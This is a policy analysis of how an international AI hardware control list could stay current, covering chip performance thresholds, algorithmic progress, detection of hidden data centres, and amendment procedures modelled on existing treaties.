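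A serious counterargument is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so much of what looked like steady invention may have come from using the same few inventions at larger scale.

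If so, a treaty that capped computing would also slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version in which capabilities stop improving once computing stops growing. But it also suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because companies kept scaling up, in which case a cap would lead them to look for methods that suit small clusters. Ho also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing. And Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to about 10¹⁸ operations, then extrapolated to 10²³. Lack of scale probably does slow progress on small clusters, but the evidence is too weak for officials to plan on a long lag.

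### Pressure from both sides

As chips improve, ordinary products reach the old thresholds, which gives officials a reason to raise them so that those products stay exempt. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, because they make a smaller amount of computing dangerous. A list that nobody revises can therefore restrict ordinary products while missing hardware that has become dangerous.

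The space between the two pressures also shrinks. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of 6,704, or 0.42 H100-equivalents, so the draft's limit of 16 is about 38 times as high. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that computing per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year, which is a fair guide to what game players will buy. If 16 H100s were the smallest dangerous amount today, and that amount fell threefold a year, a single gaming card would reach it after:

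ln 38 ÷ ln (1.3 × 3) = 2.7 years

With tenfold algorithmic progress it would take 17 months. The first figure falls to 2.4 years if hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, the faster rate given in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). From then on, any threshold would either cover gaming cards or miss dangerous amounts of computing, however quickly officials revised it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects computing limits to become unworkable at about that point.

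A gaming card has little memory and slow connections, so its TPP overstates its value for training a large model, which makes the calculation pessimistic in this respect. The calculation's starting point is a weaker assumption, because nobody knows whether the smallest dangerous amount is 16 H100s, 16,000 or some other number.

### Older chips in large numbers

Raising a threshold to exempt ordinary goods also releases every older AI chip between the old limit and the new one, unless another test still covers it. For example, if a list had only a TPP limit and officials raised it from 4,800 to 5,300, both the RTX 4090 gaming card and the A100 would leave the list. The US entry would still cover the A100, but only because of its separate density test. About 3,200 A100s have the same combined TPP as 1,000 H100s. At half its peak 16-bit speed, either group could perform 10²⁵ operations, ten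 times the draft agreement's limit for a training run, in under eight months.

BIS accepted a milder form of this effect in January 2026, when it made weaker chips eligible for case-by-case review along with the H200.

An H100 can train a better model each year because the software improves, whereas an IR-1 centrifuge does no more enrichment now than when it was built. Scher and Thiergart calculated that, with threefold yearly progress, a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Officials who remove a chip from the list because it is no longer impressive may do so just as smaller groups become able to do something dangerous with it.

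Buyers could also cluster computers that the old MTOPS limits left uncontrolled, but there is no sign that the computing needed for a given weapons simulation was falling by a factor of three every year.

### The 12,000,000 TPP limit

The November 2026 rule on rented computing avoids part of this problem by adding up all the chips that certain customers use. An older chip counts for less, but it still counts. Dividing the limit by each chip's highest dense TPP gives the number of chips that reach it:

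| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit | Equivalent in Nvidia systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 (2024) | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 GB200 racks |
| Rubin (2026) | 140,000 | 86 | 1.2 racks |

The number of leading chips needed to reach the limit has fallen ninefold in four years, a drift of 72 percent a year. By the lag formula, that number halves every 15 months. At this rate, a single next-generation rack would exceed the limit.

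A quota in the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have gone out of date in the same way. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes it as 790,000,000 TPP for each country in the middle group, equal to roughly 50,000 high-end chips at the time. The same quota would cover about 5,640 Rubin chips, or 78 racks.

Fewer chips can still supply 12,000,000 TPP, which is 47 times the draft agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters. At half of peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 31 days. Rubins with the same total TPP could do it in 15 days using 8-bit arithmetic. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a customer just under the limit in late 2028 could do in one month what takes nine months today.

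From a security point of view, BIS would therefore need to lower the limit over time. Commercial pressure will probably favor raising it. A company that now rents 100 H100-equivalents and expands 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the world's computing capacity, will pass the limit in about 25 months. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster named the limit and the method of adding up chips as key issues for companies to raise.

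### Chips sold during a gap

A corrected list stops new sales but leaves the chips already sold where they are. For a hardware list, the harm therefore depends on the rate of sales as well as on the size of the error:

chips released ≈ sales per month × months of lag

About 1.4 million H20s went to China in the 17 months before the US government required a licence, an average of about 80,000 a month. Each month's shipments were equal to roughly 12,000 H100s by TPP or 100,000 by memory bandwidth. At that rate, requiring a licence three months earlier would have kept back more H20s than the 100,000 or so A800s that four Chinese companies ordered for 2023.

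Sales are also growing, which makes the last months of a gap the worst. If sales begin at s chips a year and grow by a factor of g each year, the total after L years is:

s × (g^L − 1) ÷ ln g

With g = 2.6, a one-year gap releases a stock equal to 1.7 times the starting yearly sales, and a two-year gap releases 6 times those sales. Doubling the gap from one year to two therefore multiplies the stock by about 3.6.

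Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, considers chips already sold much harder to track than new ones, because new chips come from a few factories. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. Algorithmic progress is harder to reverse because nobody can withdraw a published method, and he rates reversing it as almost impossible.

The stock of chips bought before a list covered them matters less if the list can apply retroactively. A treaty could require owners to register those chips, much as the November 2026 rule applies to data centres that already serve Chinese companies. But registration works only if the owners comply or somebody knows where the chips are.

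### Where searches would fail

If a gap between revisions lets unregistered chips into the market, inspectors have to find them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well satellites, aircraft, electricity records and other methods would find hidden data centres of different sizes. Its answer depends largely on cooling equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Known data centres at least this large |
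|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts are worldwide estimates and leave out other buildings with steady power use, such as cold-storage warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state did try to hide its sites, inspectors could not rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

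The faster algorithms improve, the faster a dangerous project moves down this table. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the computing a project needs falls tenfold in 2.1 years. With tenfold yearly progress this takes 12 months, and with 20-fold progress, nine months. At the first two rates, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in one to two years and 1,000 in two to four. A year's delay does more damage when the requirement is near 10,000 H100s, because inspectors are then no longer likely to find the projects that a late revision allows.

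Newer chips also let the same capacity fit in a smaller building. Sixteen Rubin racks equal 10,000 H100s when measured by their highest dense TPP. The power figures in the table are for H100s, so a site with the same capacity but more efficient chips would use less electricity and need less cooling.

Ownership records help trace chips that satellites cannot find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They thought investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, still enough for many hidden sites. At the average rate of H20 sales, less than a month's deliveries matched the combined TPP of a data centre with 10,000 H100s.

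The 10,000 figure is uncertain because it relies heavily on a single satellite-image study, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but even a tenfold improvement would be far from enough to detect a cluster at the draft's limit of 16 H100s, which would fit in one or two server cabinets. An agreement with such a low limit has to rely on registering chips as they leave the factory.

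Koopmanschap and Barten were more hopeful about that task. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. If every new chip went to a registered site, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began. A list that is late to cover a new kind of chip undoes this advantage, because the hidden stock can keep growing until the list is updated.

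### When a long lag does little harm

A long delay between revisions is harmless when products are moving further into the range the list controls. For example, BIS can leave the US limit on high-bandwidth memory unchanged until ordinary products start to use such memory.

Delays also matter little when few people can buy the missing item, or when another rule covers it. For example, the suppliers' lists already restrict sales of the valves missing from Annex II. When the only error is that a list covers too much, officials can end the cost to companies by changing the list.

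Slower algorithmic progress would extend the safe delay most. The draft agreement would restrict research that makes AI more capable, and Barnett thought any halt longer than a few months would need some such restriction. If the restriction cut progress from tenfold to 1.3-fold a year, the longest safe delay, allowing a twofold error, would grow from under four months to 2.6 years. But verifying a research ban is much harder than counting chips, and a ban would slow progress less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

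### The assumptions that matter most

The formula is more sensitive to the rate of progress than to the error that officials accept. Raising k from 2 to 4 doubles the lag. With k at 2, raising yearly progress from twofold to 50-fold, the two ends of Ho's range, cuts the lag from 12 months to about two.

The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Tadepalli modelled whether this could make progress accelerate without more computing power or human researchers. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli cautioned against reading that share as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was again the rate of efficiency progress. If efficiency began by improving threefold a year and its exponential rate of improvement doubled each year, a list that could tolerate a fourfold error would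 reach that limit in 11 months instead of 15.

Another assumption is that the list starts out right. If the parties can accept at most a twofold error and set a threshold twice as high as it should be, they have no time to spare from the first day. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so they chose a low threshold. With threefold yearly progress, setting it ten times lower than necessary would add 25 months but restrict more harmless work.

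Finally, the formula describes gradual change, but some changes are sudden. Barnett pointed out that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If somebody published or stole the weights of a dangerous model, the hardware needed to use it would immediately fall by a factor of thousands. The list would then have to cover clusters too small for inspectors to find, and revising it sooner would not solve that problem.

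## Which designs and procedures would keep an AI hardware list current?

An AI hardware list would probably stay current longest if its limits changed on fixed dates unless the parties agreed otherwise. Even if a twofold error is acceptable, the list may need correcting within four to eight months, while the closest treaty precedents have taken 14 to 20 months. Better-designed entries and faster procedures can each narrow that gap.

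### Four designs and two chips

The table shows how four designs apply to Nvidia's H100 (2022) and Rubin (2026). The first two limits are illustrative, and BIS uses the other two in its rules for chip factories.

| Design | H100 | Rubin | How a seller could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two measures: TPP of 4,800, or memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second | Covered: 15,824 and 3.35 | Covered: 140,000 and 19.2 | Sell more chips that are just under both limits |
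| Relative limit: 30 percent of the TPP of the best chip on sale | Covered in 2022, not in 2026 | Covered | Launch one very fast chip to free the cheaper ones |
| Scheduled limit: 30 billion transistors, rising to 40 billion in 2029 | Covered: 80 billion | Covered: 336 billion | Order small dies and join them later |
| Manufacturing input: a 16/14-nanometre process or finer | Covered | Covered | Upgrade older chipmaking tools |

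If a list uses several measures, the most important choice is whether it controls chips that reach any one limit or only those that reach all of them. The 2022 US rule covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia could create the uncontrolled A800 just by slowing the links. If reaching one limit is enough, the seller has to keep the chip below every limit. The H20 had a TPP of only 2,368, but its memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second would have put it on the first list in the table from the start.

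A seller could still offer a chip with a TPP of 4,700 and a bandwidth of 2.9 terabytes per second. It would have about 30 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, but a buyer could make up the difference by using more chips. A limit on clusters deals with this better than a limit on chips. Fifty-four of these chips would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, although inspectors would have to know that someone had combined them in a cluster.

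Each extra measure also adds a number that can go out of date. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's leading gaming card rose from about 1 terabyte per second in 2022 to 1.8 in 2025, and the same percentage increase would take the next one past 3. Related entries can also become inconsistent with each other. Brockmann and Héau reported in *The multilateral export control regimes* that nuclear suppliers had to adjust the diameter range for composite tubes in their dual-use list in 2023 to match the centrifuges they controlled.

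A relative limit never needs a new number, but it rises as the fastest chip improves, which releases older chips from control. Thirty percent of the H100's TPP is about 4,750, close to the limit that BIS chose in 2022. Thirty percent of Rubin's is 42,000, which would release the H100 and even the B200, although better training methods keep making those chips more useful. A company could also deliberately raise the limit by selling a few units of an extremely fast chip. Relative limits make more sense for deciding which chips get the strictest treatment, with a fixed limit below them.

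### Transistor counts scheduled to 2029

BIS has already written a limit that changes on set dates. It is in the January 2025 rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that any logic chip from a 16/14-nanometre process or finer is a controlled AI chip. A supplier can overcome this presumption in three ways:

1. The chip's designer is on an approved list or meets certain conditions, such as having its headquarters in a trusted country.
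2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the package has few enough transistors.
3. An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

For the second and third routes, the limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion for exports in 2029 or later. The rule's explanation gives no figure for 2028. Mistakes like this are easy to make in a schedule, and they are hard to fix if several governments have to agree.

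Officials chose transistor counts because foundries can check them. A foundry often cannot tell how fast a customer's chip will be, because its contract may forbid it to examine the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. But it knows the area of the die and how many transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, and BIS multiplies the two to estimate the count.

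The schedule rises by about 7 percent a year, while the number of transistors in Nvidia's leading accelerator rose by 43 percent a year from the H100 to Rubin, so the leading chips will remain covered. But the schedule may be too slow for ordinary products. Apple's basic laptop processor went from 16 billion transistors in 2020 to 28 billion in 2024, or about 15 percent a year. Apple is an approved designer, so it isn't affected, but a smaller company with a similar chip could need a licence.

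An earlier version of the test relied on a transistor count that companies could get around. From 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another company combine it with other dies. In 2025 BIS therefore lowered the threshold and applied it to the finished package, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes.

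The November 2026 rule limited who can use these counts. According to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), designers can no longer use either transistor route if they or their parent companies are based in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or in the five countries, such as Malaysia, for which the rule added licence requirements. The aim was to stop Chinese-owned shell companies from splitting a design into pieces below the limit. For designers elsewhere, the increase to 35 billion still seems to be due on 1 January 2027.

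A schedule also depends on officials keeping to it. The 2025 rule gave many designers until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status. BIS extended that deadline to 31 December in a rule that took effect six days before the original date. A single government can easily make such a change. In a treaty, this flexibility would let one party press for a delay whenever a date approached, unless changing the schedule required every party's agreement.

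An AI treaty would need to lower some of its limits over time. If the computing needed for a dangerous model drops threefold a year, a cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Two of today's RTX 5090 gaming cards would exceed that last limit. A schedule of reductions can therefore keep a limit accurate for two or three years, but it can't prevent the limit from eventually covering consumer products.

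### Entries on chipmaking

Manufacturing processes change more slowly than the chips they produce. A limit at 16 nanometres would have covered every leading Nvidia data-centre accelerator since 2016 without revision. Scher and colleagues set a broader limit in their draft, which defines an "advanced" chip as one made on a 28-nanometre process or finer. They would also have inspectors track AI chips from the factory onwards.

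This approach covers too much, because phone and laptop processors are made with the same processes. BIS deals with this through its presumption and exemptions, which require someone to vet designers and packagers. In the 2025 rule, BIS approved 33 designers and 24 packaging companies at the outset and expected 375 more licence applications a year.

Slow-moving entries can still be wrong from the first day. In 2022 BIS defined advanced memory chips by a measure of their smallest features, 18 nanometres. In December 2024 it replaced this with two limits from an industry roadmap for such chips: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres and a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. But the roadmap described a theoretical chip, and real 18-nanometre memory was less dense, so the new definition missed factories that officials had meant to cover. Six weeks later they changed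 the limits to 0.0026 and 0.20.

In the same January rule, BIS added to its control list parts and software that improve the precision of older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Otherwise, a factory could buy an uncontrolled machine and upgrade it. Factories can also make finer circuits on older machines by printing each layer in several passes, though this costs more.

Controls on chipmaking tools do not affect chips that already exist, and they weaken as more countries learn to make the tools. They work best as a supplement to chip controls, giving officials time to correct the entries for chips. If a new accelerator falls outside the chip entry, inspectors at the factory will at least know how many exist.

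### How much warning roadmaps give

Chip companies' roadmaps give one to three years' notice of their leading products. In March 2025, Nvidia published detailed plans for Rubin, about 17 months before shipments began, and named Feynman, which is due in 2028. This is enough notice for even a slow international body to prepare, but the plans can change, as Nvidia's have for Rubin Ultra.

Roadmaps are least useful for anticipating chips designed around the rules, which are the ones officials most need warning about. Leading chips are normally far above the existing limits, so the list already covers them. The gaps came from the A800 and H20, which were on no roadmap because Nvidia designed them in response to the rules.

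A review triggered by product announcements would therefore miss the most important cases or start too late. Companies could also influence it by announcing a fast consumer product early to argue for a higher limit, much as computer makers did with the 32-processor servers that almost none of them had ready in 2002. An announcement should be enough to start a review, but officials should wait for sales figures and independent tests before they loosen the controls.

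Factories are a better source of warning. Under the 2025 rule, foundries must report quarterly on the AI chips they make for designers that BIS has not individually approved, including model names and quantities. Each report is due a month after the quarter ends, so a chip made at the start of a quarter can go unreported for four months. A treaty could instead require the report when a design first reaches the factory, which for an advanced chip is several months before manufacturing finishes.

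### How fast existing procedures work

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the obvious model for a fixed yearly review. Its yearly meetings are partly why correcting the old computer limits could take about 20 months. Since 2022 the larger problem has been reaching agreement, because all 42 members, including Russia, must consent to a change. Brockmann and Héau found that all four main export control groups still made at least limited updates in 2023, despite the deep divide over the war in Ukraine. But two of the groups that include Russia, those for missiles and nuclear supplies, could not agree on a public statement for the second year in a row. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers and advanced chip technology to its own list without waiting for Wassenaar, alongside partners that had adopted similar controls.

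The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines a schedule with a simple way to speed it up. The original text would have halved the use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000 for richer countries, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They made these changes by "adjustment", which works as follows:

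1. A party submits its proposal at least six months before the yearly meeting.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting.
3. The decision binds every party six months after the treaty's depositary circulates it, with no need for ratification.

In September 2007, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out HCFCs, a group of substitutes for CFCs, more quickly. This adjustment took effect in May 2008, about 14 months after the process began, counting the six months' notice required beforehand. But an adjustment can only change the limits for chemicals that the treaty already covers. To add a new group, HFCs, the parties needed an amendment. They adopted it in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, but it binds only the countries that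 ratify it. An AI treaty that separated adjustments from amendments in the same way could change a TPP limit quickly, but might take years to add a new kind of chip or measure.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states can approve changes to the lists of chemicals by not objecting. The head of the convention's secretariat has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change, and an executive council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the council supports the change, it passes unless a member state objects within another 90 days. It takes effect 180 days after members are told it has passed. Even if nobody objects, the process can take about 14 months.

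Member states first changed the convention's lists of chemicals after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents in October 2018, and the council backed the proposal in January 2019. Russia objected, so the proposal went to the full conference, which approved it in November 2019 along with a Russian one. The changes took effect in June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

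| Procedure | If the parties do not agree | Time from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar yearly review | The old list stays | Up to about 20 months, including national law |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | A two-thirds majority can decide | About 14 months in 2007–08 |
| Chemical weapons lists | The conference decides | About 14 months if nobody objects; almost 20 in 2018–20 |
| Urgent change in the draft AI agreement | The change ends after 30 days | None |

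Article 16(b), the rule for amending Annex II, is faster in theory because a change takes effect four months after the IAEA's Board adopts it. But the rule has gone unused, which shows that a short legal delay does little to keep a list current if nobody starts the process.

### The thirty-day rule in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would give a technical body much more power than any of these treaties do. Its director-general would serve a four-year term under an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. An urgent change would work in three steps:

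1. The director decides that waiting would pose a security risk and changes a limit at once.
2. The change remains in effect for thirty days.
3. After that it needs the council's approval, and any council member can veto it.

The director could use this power for the limits on training runs, the size of clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research, but not for the annexes that would define AI chips and list chipmaking equipment. The technical body could propose changes to those annexes but could not impose them, even for a month. This restriction matters more for chip factories than for clusters. The draft already counts any chip that someone could configure for AI, but a chipmaking tool missing from the annex would stay off the list until the ordinary procedure was complete.

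Thirty days is also short compared with the draft's other deadlines. Scher and colleagues thought the cluster limit might have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents. Owners of clusters between 8 and 16 would then have to move their chips to monitored sites. Countries have 120 days to do this when the agreement first takes effect. Any transfer needs 14 days' notice, and countries update their chip registers only every 90 days. An urgent cut to the limit could therefore expire before most owners had complied or inspectors had identified them.

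The draft gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so a member might be able to cancel an urgent change on the first day. The draft also has no provision to stop the director from issuing the same change again on day 31, but the director would be unlikely to do so against the wishes of the United States or China, since the council can recall the director.

The power would be more useful if urgent changes lasted longer. A period of 120 days would give the council time for serious talks and owners time to comply. States may refuse to hand over that much authority, and the chemical weapons procedure shows how much they value the right to object. They might accept it within narrow bounds, for example if the director could halve the cluster limit once but not change it further. The Declaration of London is a warning against the opposite arrangement, in which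 each state could tighten the lists on its own.

### The costs of frequent revision

Companies bear much of the burden of sudden changes. The day after the November 2026 rule took effect, The Business Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC was halting affected orders for chips made with processes of 16 nanometres and below. In Malaysia, one of the five countries with new licence requirements, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) still contained questions about specific foundry provisions two months after the January 16 rule took effect.

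These complaints are mostly about surprise and unclear wording, so they apply less to changes made on known dates. A company can plan for a limit that falls every January more easily than for one that stays fixed for three years and then changes without notice. Keeping the same formula also helps, because engineers can recalculate one number without learning a new rule.

Scheduled cuts are much safer for cluster limits than for export limits. Advance notice of a limit on sales gives buyers time to stockpile, which is why BIS rejected a six-month delay in 2022. The draft's cluster limit covers what people may keep outside monitored sites, so it also applies to chips bought before the deadline.

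Frequent talks also give governments more chances to bargain over unrelated matters. The simultaneous approval of the Western and Russian proposals in 2019 suggests that states may need to trade concessions even when the chemistry is clear. A schedule that continues by default reduces this problem, because a government that wants looser limits can't get them by blocking a decision. But if AI progress slowed and the limits became needlessly strict, a single government could refuse to relax them. Allowing changes by a two-thirds vote would help in a large treaty, but in a council of two, both governments would still have to agree.

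### A yearly calendar

The example treaty list below has two parts. The chip entry covers any accelerator with a TPP of at least 4,800 or a memory bandwidth of at least 3 terabytes per second. The cluster limit starts at 16 H100-equivalents and falls by a factor of 1.73 every six months, or threefold a year. The parties can change either part, but the cluster limit keeps falling if they do nothing.

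| Date | Step | Cluster limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The year's limits take effect. Factories file production reports, and do so again each quarter. | 16 |
| February | The technical body tests new accelerators and the fastest gaming cards. | 16 |
| March | Chip companies present their roadmaps, and the body forecasts which ordinary products will reach a limit within two years. | 16 |
| 15 April | The body publishes its proposals. Companies and outside experts have six weeks to comment. | 16 |
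| 15 June | The final proposals go to the parties, which have 90 days to object. | 16 |
| 1 July | The first scheduled cut takes effect. | 9.2 |
| 13 September | Proposals without objections become final. | 9.2 |
| October | The parties meet to decide on the rest. | 9.2 |
| 1 November | The body publishes the limits for the coming year. | 9.2 |
| 1 January | The new limits take effect. | 5.3, unless the parties chose another |

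The comment period exists because, as Evans argued, regulators, companies and scientists interpret the same list differently and should all help maintain it. The February tests would cover software as well as chips. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring medium-sized training runs to show how fast algorithms are improving, so the body could check whether threefold is still the right rate.

At the start of the year, it would take 17 H100s or two Rubins to exceed the cluster limit. A year later, six H100s, one Rubin or 13 RTX 5090 gaming cards would be enough. If algorithms improved tenfold instead of threefold, the right limit by then would be 1.6. The scheduled limit would be more than three times that, so the director would have to make an urgent cut during the year.

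With only a yearly review, the chip entry could take more than 20 months to cover a new kind of chip. A chip that appeared just after the proposals came out in April would not be covered until January of the year after next. That is too slow, and the draft agreement has no emergency route for updating the chip entry, so the calendar needs one. Makers could file a chip's specifications 60 days before its first sale, and the director could then add the chip to the list until the October meeting.

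For example, the H20's specifications were public in November 2023, so an emergency entry could have covered the chip by January 2024, 15 months before the US government required a licence. That would have stopped most of the roughly 1.4 million sales, if the director had recognised fast memory as a reason to act.
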